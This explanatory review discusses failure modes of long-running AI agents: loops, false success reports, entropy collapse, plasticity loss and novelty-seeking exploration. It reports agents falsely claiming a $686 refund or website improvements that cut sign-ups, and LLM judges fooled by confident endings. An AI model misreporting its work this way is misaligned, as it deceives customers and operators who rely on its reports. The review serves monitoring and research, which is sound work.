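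The second figure matters more for a long run, since few agents can keep months of history in context. *DeLoop* also found that the agent repeated its last call 48.8% of the time when the record of that call was deleted, compared with 3.3% when the record was there. But keeping a record isn't enough to prevent loops over a whole run. The agent still looped in more than half of its runs when summaries listed its past actions.

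Newer and larger models also loop, and loops often accompany failure. With summarised histories, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs that contained a loop and 12% of those that didn't. Loops probably cause some of these failures by using up steps, but hard tasks also make both more likely. Seah and colleagues used a language model to label transcripts, and it flagged repetitive actions much more often on hard tasks.

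Blocking repeated calls can hide an agent's tendency to repeat them if the operator logs only the calls that go through. With a blocker in place, Qwen3-8B still issued repeat calls in 71.3% of tasks, about the same as without one.

### Loops that nothing stops

A detector helps little if the program has no way to stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* confirmed 68 loops without a reliable limit in 47 projects. The most common type, with 17 cases, was unlimited retries after an error. Another 16 loops kept calling tools for as long as the model requested them, and 14 were conversations between agents with no maximum number of turns.

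Many of these programs had an exit that depended on the model's output. In one assistant published by Nvidia, the program checked whether the model's reply was usable. If it wasn't, the program added a message asking for "a real output" and tried again. A model that kept returning empty replies would keep the program running, with a longer and more expensive history each time. Capping each agent call at ten turns also won't stop the program if an outer loop can restart the call forever.

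The 47 projects are 0.7% of the 6,549 that the study searched, but the true share may be higher because the search covered only faults visible in the code and excluded agents that continue without making progress for other reasons. The programs it identified could run forever, but not all of them necessarily had.

### When the agent reports success

An agent can make false progress without repeating itself. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied customer-service agents that could change records in a simulated database. One agent told a customer it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. False claims like this accounted for 45% of failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks.

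The figure was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the system's state. Independent checking may explain the difference, but the telecom result covers only one domain and 15 false claims.

A common safeguard is to have another language model read the transcript. Advani tested five models as judges, with several prompts each, and measured how often they rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best judge scored 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. They tended to rate a run as less suspicious when it ended with a confident message, as false successes do.

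A simple classifier trained on labelled examples scored about 0.83. When Advani set it to flag 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, half of the conversations it flagged were not false successes. It also became much less accurate when moved between airline and retail tasks. The classifier learns what false claims tend to look like, so it can help a person decide which conversations to check, but it can't replace checking the database.

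### Who decides whether a change helped

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested whether a better judge could solve this problem over repeated cycles of work. Their agent edited a website to attract more sign-ups. After each change, a simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of invented visitors would sign up, based on the page's size, the length of its text, the number of steps and whether the page had a clear sign-up prompt. The agent could not reach the simulator over the network.

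An evaluator decided whether to keep each change or restore the previous version. In one condition, the agent evaluated itself. In another, a stronger model judged the change from the agent's summary, the full files, the edits and its own past verdicts. In the third, the decision was based on the simulator's count. Each condition had three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles. In 56% of them, sign-ups stayed level or fell.

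| Evaluator | Changes without a gain that it accepted | Real gains that it rejected | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent itself | 100% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 40% | 37.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulator's count | 0%, by definition | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In one run, the agent described all six of its changes as improvements, although sign-ups fell after the last three. It first removed unnecessary steps and rewrote the page, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 47, then 95, then 104. It then added customer praise and another email box, and sign-ups fell to 98, 97 and 91. The plateau rule with k = 3 would have raised an alarm at the sixth cycle, because the best value had been 104 since the third.

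The stronger model was more critical, but 44% of the changes it accepted still made things worse. It could see exactly what had changed on the page but not how the simulated visitors would respond, so it relied on what usually sounds like good design.

Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task whose success was visible in the files. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge made no mistakes, and the gap between it and the external evaluator disappeared. The agent's own verdicts were still wrong half the time because it kept accepting changes that added nothing. A model that reads the work can therefore judge it well when the work itself contains the evidence.

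This was a pilot with one agent model, one open-ended task and one task with visible requirements. The judge's percentages are based on very few cases. It accepted nine changes, four of them harmful, and rejected three of eight real gains. Park and Choi also chose how the simulated visitors behaved. If customer praise had attracted visitors, both the agent and the judge would have looked better. The direction of the result is plausible and fits Advani's findings, but the size of the gap may be different on a real website.

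The external evaluator also had a weakness. When the agent removed the email verification step, the simulator counted more sign-ups and accepted the change. The judge had sensibly rejected such a change because it would let in unverified users. An external measure doesn't rely on the agent's account of its work, but it can still reward the wrong thing.

Park and Choi describe an agent that ran on a real web service for 61 cycles over six weeks. The agent judged its own work by whether it produced new analysis, and it accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat. After the operators switched to an external evaluator that checked real outcomes, the agent moved from writing analysis to releasing changes. This was a single deployment with no comparison, and Park and Choi present it only as the reason for their experiment.

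### A monitoring procedure

At every step, the scaffold should log the call, even if it was blocked, along with its result, cost and the parts of the state that the job is supposed to change. Before comparing entries, it should put arguments in a standard order and remove time stamps. A separate process should record the outside measure somewhere the agent can't edit. Park and Choi also recommend adding new entries without overwriting old ones, so that nobody can later alter the record to make a month without progress look like a good one. They didn't test this advice, but it takes little effort to follow.

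The operator should then run the detectors on past runs that a person has judged healthy, and count the false alarms. Even a detector that is wrong in only 1% of hourly checks will raise about seven false alarms in 30 days. The longest healthy stretch without a gain is a reasonable starting value for k, and ordinary variation in the outside measure gives a lower limit for δ. The operator should recheck the thresholds for entropy and text similarity whenever the model or the job changes.

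Loop detection needs to treat legitimate waits separately. Before waiting for a job, the agent can register the job's name, a deadline and what would count as progress. The scaffold can then ignore repeated checks until the deadline passes or the job stops making progress.

The alarms call for different responses:

- If the run reaches its limit on steps, time or spending, the scaffold should stop it. The limit must cover the outermost loop, and the model must have no say in it.
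- If a call returns the same result three times outside a registered wait, the scaffold should warn the agent, then stop it if the repetition continues. In *RADAgent* (2026), which automates the analysis of DNA-sequencing data, such warnings ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. The other two ran until they reached a limit on calls.
- If the outside measure stays flat for longer than it did in healthy runs, the operator should call in a person. The alarm can't settle whether the agent should persist or change direction.
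- If the agent reports success and the outside measure disagrees, the scaffold should reject the result and alert a person straight away.

When an agent has to stop, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that it save its state and report what it finished, why it couldn't continue and what might help. Whoever takes over should check that report against the log, because the agent that got stuck wrote it.

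## How learning narrows behaviour, and how to keep options open

What an agent has already learned can stop it from improving, even as it keeps working. Its memory can fill with advice that leads back to one familiar routine. Its policy, the probabilities it gives to possible actions, can concentrate on a few of them. Its neural network can gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. If the agent's weights stay fixed, only its memory can narrow its behaviour.

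### A good route that hides a better one

*APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates exploration collapse in a maze of 25 rooms. The agent had 20 attempts of ten steps each and saw only a description of its current room and the exits. One version used Reflexion, in which the model writes a short review after each attempt and reads it before the next. The Reflexion agent settled on a route to a reward worth 40 and never found another worth 80. A version with no memory sometimes found the larger reward, although its average score was lower. Reflexion's reviews covered only what the agent had done, so they contained no information about rooms it had never entered.

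Wiping the agent's memory would be a poor remedy. Reflexion finished with a higher average score than the memoryless agent in each of nine text adventure games. The agent needs to keep what it has learned and also track what it hasn't tried.

### A map of untried branches

APEX does this with a map of milestones, such as "collect the brass lantern". For each milestone, the map records which others the agent must reach first, how often the agent has tried it, the average reward and how much the reward varied.

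During an episode, APEX scores every milestone whose prerequisites the agent has met and picks the one with the highest score. The agent pursues that milestone until it reports success or runs out of steps (40 for a new milestone, 20 for one it has tried before). APEX then chooses again.

Every five episodes, a language model reads summaries of the recent attempts and corrects the map. It also decides how much reward each milestone earned. A milestone then gets credit for what it made possible:

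G(v) = r(v) + γ × Σ G(u)

Here r(v) is the milestone's own reward, the sum covers the milestones it directly unlocked in that episode, and γ is 0.6. If a key has no reward of its own but opens a treasure room worth 50, the key's credit is 0 + 0.6 × 50 = 30. Without this step, the agent would soon learn to ignore keys.

The last step, Fork Discovery, looks for actions the agent could have taken in recent episodes but never did, and adds as many as six of them to the map. In the game Pentari, it added "open chest", and the average score rose from 28 to 43. Fork Discovery runs on a fixed schedule, whether or not progress has stalled, and stops after episode 30.

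### Choosing between a safe option and an uncertain one

APEX still has to decide which milestone to try next. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, adds a bonus to options with few trials:

score = average reward + c × √(ln N / n)

N is the total number of trials, n is the number for this option, and c sets how strongly the rule favours exploration. Suppose the agent has tried option A 20 times, with an average of 40, and option B once, for a reward of 30. With c = 20:

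- A: 40 + 20 × √(ln 21 / 20) ≈ 48
- B: 30 + 20 × √(ln 21 / 1) ≈ 65

The rule picks B because one trial gives little information about it. If B keeps yielding 30, its bonus shrinks, and after three more trials the rule goes back to A.

Thompson sampling, APEX's default, randomly draws a plausible average reward for each option, based on its past results, and picks the option with the highest draw. APEX treats an option with a single trial as extremely uncertain, with a standard deviation of 100. If A's rewards typically vary by about 10, Thompson sampling picks B about 46% of the time. If B had been tried five times, with the same average of 30 and as much variation as A, it would be picked only about 2% of the time. Given the same results, UCB always makes the same choice, while Thompson sampling usually picks the option that looks better but occasionally tries the other. In APEX, both rules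 try every new milestone before returning to an old one.

A simpler rule, epsilon-greedy, picks the best-looking option 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. On the game Zork1, it scored 48.0, compared with 59.7 for UCB and 73.0 for Thompson sampling. Li and colleagues set UCB's c to 10 to suit the size of the games' scores. With that value, UCB would still choose B in the example above.

### Where the map helped

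The table shows average scores over the last five of 50 episodes. EvoTest repeatedly revises the agent's prompt, memory and tools, and ACE maintains a growing playbook of strategies.

| Game | No memory | Best rival | APEX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zork1 | 39.8 | 59.8 (Reflexion) | 73.0 |
| Balances | 11.0 | 20.0 (Reflexion) | 23.0 |
| Zork3 | 2.8 | 3.0 (Reflexion) | 4.6 |
| Temple | 6.2 | 10.0 (EvoTest) | 20.8 |
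| Pentari | 6.0 | 19.0 (ACE) | 46.0 |
| Ludicorp | 13.6 | 48.0 (EvoTest) | 58.8 |
| Deephome | 17.2 | 56.8 (EvoTest) | 103.4 |
| Detective | 70.0 | 314.0 (EvoTest) | 322.0 |
| Ztuu | 0.0 | 25.0 (EvoTest) | 29.0 |

APEX scored highest in every game, but its lead on Detective was under 3%, and its leads on Balances and Ztuu were small compared with how much scores varied between episodes. The scores also seem to come from one run per game.

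On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on realistic websites, APEX averaged 55.9%. The best rival, which rereads transcripts of its earlier attempts, averaged 50.5%. Most of the gain came from the Reddit and GitLab tasks. On the map website, APEX scored 57.6% and the memoryless agent scored 56.3%, ahead of every other learning method. The gain was also small on the content-management site (CMS), at 55.1% against 53.8%. On CMS tasks the agents had never attempted, APEX scored 52.7%, slightly behind the transcript method's 53.1%.

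Removing Fork Discovery had the largest effect in Ztuu, where the score fell from 29 to 5. Revising the map after every episode lowered APEX's Zork1 score to 34.6, below that of the agent with no memory. Li and colleagues suggest that one episode contains too little new experience for a stable update. They also acknowledge that the map can't include strategies for which the agent's experience contains no evidence.

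### How reinforcement learning uses up variety

An agent that learns by changing its weights can narrow its behaviour even when its memory is empty. Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

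Suppose a model uses one approach 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. If the common approach earns the reward and training raises its share to 90%, entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If the rare approach earns the reward and rises to 30%, entropy grows to 0.88 bits. As *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the direction depends on whether training rewards actions that were already likely. To a first approximation:

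ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(v), Δz(v))

π(v) is the probability of token v, and Δz(v) is how much the update raises the token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. In practice the covariance usually stays positive, because the model's likely choices also tend to earn rewards. Each update then narrows the pool of attempts the model learns from next, a process called entropy collapse.

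Cui and colleagues studied it across eleven models in 2025. According to *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a summary of their work, entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 training steps, about a twelfth of the total. The models made 76% of their eventual gains in the same period. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the team's guide to its method, gives the relationship between a model's score R and its entropy H as

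R = −a × e^H + b

where a and b are constants fitted to each case. When entropy reaches zero, e^H is 1, so the formula predicts a ceiling of b − a however long training continues.

Other papers report the same stall. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), entropy ran out after about 175 steps under GRPO, a standard training method, and the test score levelled off at about the same point. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. The timing alone does not show that low entropy caused these stalls. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) offers better evidence of a causal link, because its researchers strengthened the reward for entropy in the training objective, which prevented the collapse and improved test results.

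### Keeping the policy open

Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which restrain updates to the few tokens with the largest covariance. KL-Cov raised the average over seven benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but by only two points for the 7-billion-parameter version.

Other options are simpler. Most training methods "clip" updates, which limits how far one step can raise or lower a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that choosing these two limits well can prevent entropy collapse without an entropy reward. Entrocraft, from *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026), discards selected attempts so that entropy follows a curve the developer chooses. For agents that operate a computer, *ENVS* (2026) trains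 the model to imitate a range of actions. The trained agent's choices were more varied than the original model's, whereas conventional reinforcement learning made choices less varied.

However, higher entropy is not a reliable sign of better learning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites earlier work that deliberately minimised entropy and still improved performance. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared six training methods on two model sizes and found that entropy did not predict which method would be most accurate. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7B model still solved 71% of the MATH500 benchmark problems.

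Part of the explanation is that wrong attempts were generally more varied than right ones. Training can therefore reduce entropy just by removing mistakes, which is harmless. Losing correct strategies is more worrying. Yu and colleagues measured this loss by sorting valid solutions by strategy and calculating the effective number of strategies, e^H, where H is the entropy of the strategy distribution in natural logarithms. Two equally common strategies count as 2, while a 90/10 split counts as about 1.4. The number fell in every trained model they could assess.

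Clip-Cov also failed in one of their runs, where the 7B model's MATH500 score dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its answers grew until they hit the length limit. Once nearly every attempt failed, training had almost nothing to reward. Each method had only one run per model size, so these results do not show how often Clip-Cov fails, but an operator should save earlier versions of the weights before trying it.

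### New solutions, or old ones more often?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it better at finding solutions it could already produce. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better than the original base models with one attempt, but that the base models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one maths benchmark, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

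For example, suppose a base model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving one problem and a 2% chance of solving another. After training, its chances are 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues concluded that a trained model mostly reuses reasoning the base model already had, but that learning from a stronger model's worked solutions could extend its range.

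The newest evidence supports part of this. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4B model on 120 competition problems. Training raised its pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, but with 256 attempts per problem, the trained model did no better than the base model (61.4% against 61.6%). The trained model also started its answers in fewer ways, averaging 3.2 distinct openings in 16 attempts, compared with 15.6 before training.

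But sharpening the base model's probabilities did not reproduce the gain on these problems. Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the answers and substituted the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the pass@1 gain. The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained model, although its lead over the base model could be chance. Training therefore taught the model something useful about a small number of decisions, and much of the loss of variety seems to have been unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish that training created solutions the base model could never reach.

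Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the hardest problems contribute so little. GRPO scores each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If exactly one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4, so the model learns to favour the success. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would fail all eight about 85% of the time.

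Their remedy starts with problems that the model can barely solve, or can't quite solve, in 256 attempts. A stronger model writes worked solutions to 20 of them, and the weaker model learns from these before ordinary reinforcement learning begins. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5.

Cai and colleagues present their result as reinforcement learning moving beyond the base model's limits, but the teacher supplied the missing ideas, and Yue and colleagues had already found that teaching can move a model beyond those limits. The two results are therefore more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. At least for small models working on maths, training on a model's own attempts mainly makes it more reliable at producing solutions it could already find, and a little outside help can enable it to find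 new ones. A long-running agent that trains only on its own successes therefore risks getting steadily better at only a fixed set of tasks.

### When a network stops learning

Outside help is useful only if the network can still learn from it. Loss of plasticity means a network gradually becomes worse at learning new things. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills.

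Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image-recognition networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and the average difficulty stayed the same. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a much simpler linear network, or worse.

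In another experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five at a time. At first, its earlier learning made it more accurate than networks trained from scratch on the same objects. That advantage was gone after 40 kinds, and by the end it was 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch.

The result most relevant to agents came from a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its environment stayed the same for 50 million steps. The robot improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse, and by 20 million it was failing every episode. Most of the units in its network had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active.

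Dohare and colleagues got the best results with continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, also helped and kept the image networks improving for at least 5,000 tasks. It worked less well for the ant, whose network's weights became too small for it to commit to a good way of walking. Several popular techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the loss of learning ability worse.

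### Do large language models lose plasticity too?

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight language models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters, on a repeating sequence of eight languages. They trained on each language for 5 billion tokens before switching to the next. After every full cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not in the sequence, and measured how quickly it learned.

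At first, practice with other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model got worse at it, but larger models lasted longer. The fitted relationship is

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, and T is the number of tasks before the decline begins. A model with ten times the parameters would last about 6.7 times as long. For a billion parameters, the formula gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That fits earlier findings on models of this size, but it is still an extrapolation from much smaller ones. The measured decline was also small, nothing like the ant's collapse.

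Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no single cause of the deterioration. In a 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer went dormant. But the 12-million-parameter model deteriorated badly even though its number of dormant units didn't keep rising.

It is also unclear how much of the decline in learning ability depends on sudden changes between tasks. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that one small network fell from perfect accuracy to chance after 50 abruptly changing tasks, while gradual transitions preserved most of its ability to learn. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues still saw a decline when they mixed all eight languages together from the start. Gradual change probably delays the problem, but operators should not rely on it to prevent it. Periodically testing a copy of the model on a subject outside its normal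 work, as in the Vietnamese test, would show whether the network can still learn.

### What the fixes cost

| Fix | Cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Map of milestones | $318 for all WebArena tasks, against $306 with Reflexion | Misses strategies that left no trace in the agent's experience |
| Entropy reward or new clipping limits | Little extra computing, but some trial runs | Higher entropy may not improve results |
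| Worked solutions from a teacher | Up to 768 attempts per problem in each round, plus a stronger model | Depends on having a better teacher |
| Penalty on large weights | Almost nothing | Can stop the agent from committing to good behaviour |
| Continual backpropagation | Tracking and resetting a few units | Dohare and colleagues tested it only on small networks |
| Retraining from scratch | Possibly millions of dollars for a large language model | Too slow and expensive to repeat often |

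Changing the memory first makes sense for most operators, because they can inspect it and undo a bad change. Keeping the weights fixed also avoids entropy collapse and loss of plasticity during the run. Operators who do train the weights can add a weight penalty and adjust the clipping limits with little overhead, and retrain only if a copy of the model fails its learning test.

These recommendations rest on short runs. APEX had 50 episodes per game, Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of their curriculum, and the experiments in which models wrote their own exercises lasted five rounds. The plasticity experiments were much longer, but they used image networks, a simulated robot and small language models, none of which ran a business or carried out research. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) notes that researchers usually test each self-improvement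 method in only one kind of setting. A method that works in one setting may not work in another. A model can check a maths answer by solving the problem several times and taking the most common result, but a robot can't use a vote to decide which way of moving an object was correct.

Short tests can also miss a collapse entirely. Anyone who had stopped the ant experiment after 3 million steps would have seen only improvement.

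## Rewarding novelty: methods and their failures

Keeping options open helps only if the agent eventually tries them. Novelty pressure makes this more likely by favouring behaviour because it is new. The argument for it starts from the fact that an agent rewarded for getting closer to its goal can get stuck in a dead end.

### The deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley demonstrated this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) with simulated robots in two mazes. Each robot had six sensors for nearby walls, four for the direction of the goal, and a small neural network that steered it. Evolution improved the networks by copying and mutating the ones with the best scores. In the objective-driven version, robots that finished closer to the goal scored higher.

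In the harder maze, dead ends lead towards the goal, while the real route passes through places that score much worse. Selection therefore removes robots partway along the real route, because they score lower than robots stuck in dead ends. Lehman and Stanley call this deception and compare it to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens only when you push them together.

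Their alternative, novelty search, used the same networks and settings but scored each robot by how far its final position was from those of other robots. It used the goal only to check whether a robot had reached it. As a control, they ran a version that assigned scores at random.

| Score based on | Medium maze solved | Average attempts, medium maze | Hard maze solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
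| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 18,274 | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 56,334 | 3 of 40 runs |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 runs | – | 4 of 40 runs |

In the hard maze, measuring the distance to the goal was no more useful than picking robots at random.

The same thing happened with a two-legged robot learning to walk. A reward for distance can favour robots that fall as far forward as possible, which is a poor start for walking. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for objective-driven search.

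Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), objective-driven search failed in all 50 runs on at least one maze, but novelty search solved one maze in only 14 of 50 runs.

### One round of novelty search

Novelty search repeats four steps:

1. Describe each new behaviour by a few numbers, such as the coordinates where the robot stopped.
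2. Find its k nearest neighbours among the current robots and an archive of past behaviours, and average the distances to them.
3. Copy and mutate the robots with the highest averages.
4. Add a behaviour to the archive if its average is above a threshold.

The score in the second step is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbours of x.

Suppose k is 2 and the goal is at (0, 16), just behind the wall of a dead end. The archive holds three robots that stopped in the dead end, at (0, 5), (0, 9) and (0, 10). Two new robots stop at (0, 11) and (12, 0).

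| New robot | Distance to goal | Distances to two nearest neighbours | Novelty score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 11) | 5 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| (12, 0) | 20 | 13 and 15 | 14 |

Novelty search keeps the second robot, whereas objective-driven selection would keep the first, which has gone deeper into the dead end. If the threshold is 6, the second robot also enters the archive. The next robot to stop at (12, 0) will then have neighbours at distances 0 and 13 and score only 6.5, so selection increasingly favours robots that stop elsewhere.

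Lehman and Stanley used the squared distance and set k to 15. The best k can depend on the problem. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) also got its best results with 15 in the medium and hard mazes, but 10 worked better in an extremely hard one.

Novelty search didn't have to try everything here, because a great many different networks stop at the same spot and the walls limit the number of spots. It depends on some constraint of this kind, without which it could easily become an exhaustive search.

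### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search puts little pressure on solutions to improve. If one robot has already reached a spot, a faster robot that reaches the same spot gets almost no reward. Quality-diversity methods address this by keeping the best solution found for each kind of behavior.

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simple version called MAP-Elites. Suppose an engineer wants fast robots. Speed is the measure of performance, and the engineer also picks a few features that should vary, such as height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid, with one cell for tall, heavy robots, another for tall, light ones, and so on. MAP-Elites then works like this:

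1. Generate some random designs, test them, and put each in the cell that matches its height and weight. If two designs belong in the same cell, keep the faster one.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a slightly changed copy of its design.
3. Test the copy's speed, height and weight.
4. If the matching cell is empty or holds a slower design, put the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to step 2.

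Suppose a tall robot that runs at 3 metres per second produces a short one that runs at only 1. An ordinary search for speed would discard the short robot. MAP-Elites keeps it if it is the fastest short robot so far, and one of its descendants may be faster than any tall robot. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of some of their best solutions and found that their lineages had often passed through many different regions of the grid.

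The MAP-Elites paper tested the method on small pattern-recognition networks. MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than three other methods and found a better single solution than evolution that selected only for performance. The paper describes these results, from 20 runs per method, as preliminary.

The collection is useful even to someone who needs only one solution at a time. *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* (2020) cites walking robots that recovered quickly from joint damage because they had a stock of different gaits. LORIA's *Quality Diversity Algorithms* lists more recent uses, including Google's AlphaEvolve system for discovering mathematics and the search for prompts that make Meta's Llama 3 misbehave. A vending agent could similarly keep its most profitable plan for each combination of product range and price level, so that it had alternatives it had already tested when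 its usual plan stopped working. Some agents that rewrite their own code keep archives of earlier versions for the same reason.

### Curiosity rewards for a single agent

Evolution compares many candidates at once. A single learner needs a different arrangement, usually a bonus added to its ordinary reward:

total reward = task reward + β × curiosity bonus

where β sets how much curiosity counts.

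The simplest bonus depends on n, the number of times the agent has been in a situation. A bonus of 1/√n is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. This works on a small board but works badly for an agent that sees camera images or web pages, because almost every observation is slightly different and so has a count of one.

Another option is to reward prediction error. The agent predicts what it will observe after each action, and the bonus is the size of its mistake. Familiar places become predictable and no longer produce a bonus, so the agent moves on.

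### The noisy television

Prediction error stops working as a novelty bonus when part of the environment is impossible to predict. Suppose an agent can either open a door or toss a coin. The door always opens, which we record as 1. The agent first predicts 0.5 and halves its error each time it opens the door, so its bonuses, the squared errors, are 0.25, then about 0.06, then about 0.02. Even if it opens the door forever, the bonuses add up to only about 0.33.

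The coin gives 0 or 1 at random. The best possible prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every toss. After 100 tosses the agent has earned a total reward of 25, and it can keep collecting reward at the same rate forever without learning anything.

An agent with a bonus for surprising results could keep watching a screen of random static, because each new image is unpredictable. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. The agent could also collect the bonus by rerunning the same experiment with new random seeds, or by refreshing a page that shows a random quotation. Basing the bonus on visit counts doesn't help if every screen of static is treated as a new place.

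*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons a prediction can be wrong. The agent may have too little experience, which is the only one of the four that is a reason to explore. The outcome may also be random, the predictor may lack the necessary information or capacity, or training may have failed to find a good predictor.

Their method, random network distillation (RND), changes what the agent has to predict. It uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, so it turns each observation x into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The predictor f̂ learns to reproduce those numbers for the observations the agent has collected. The bonus is

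‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

which is usually small for observations like those the predictor has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones. The predictor receives the observation itself, so chance plays no part in the answer. A coin has only two faces, and the predictor soon learns the right output for both.

Burda and colleagues tested RND on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are rare. Agents rewarded only with the curiosity bonus consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms. Among agents also rewarded for points, the best often found 22.

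"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lets the curiosity bonus carry over after "game over", so that the agent will risk dying to reach a new room. If the game's points also carried over, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. The method therefore calculates the two kinds of reward separately and carries over only the curiosity bonus.

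### Rewarding progress instead of surprise

RND makes the prediction target deterministic, but a screen of static still supplies an endless stream of new images. Rewarding learning progress deals with this more directly, because the agent gets a bonus only when its predictions improve. Its prediction error for the coin stays at 0.25, so the coin's bonus is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The door's bonus is 0.19 after the first improvement, 0.05 after the second, and soon almost nothing.

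In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) built a version that compares the logarithms of the errors. A second network estimates how large the previous predictor's error would have been on average. They tested it in Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version of the task, the agent could also choose an action that froze the car and returned random numbers.

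| Bonus based on | Regions visited without noise | Regions visited with noise | Relative loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement between several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error for things the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

The method in the last row is meant to ignore noise outside the agent's control. Here, the agent's own action switched the noise on, which may be why the method did so badly.

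Learning progress lost the least coverage when noise was added, but four of the six other methods covered more of the environment without noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version could also be chance, since each method had only five runs and the results for learning progress varied a lot. The evidence from a larger 3D maze is stronger. Agents rewarded for learning progress visited the most places there, both when one wall showed static and when an action triggered random pictures. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from past observations did slightly better.

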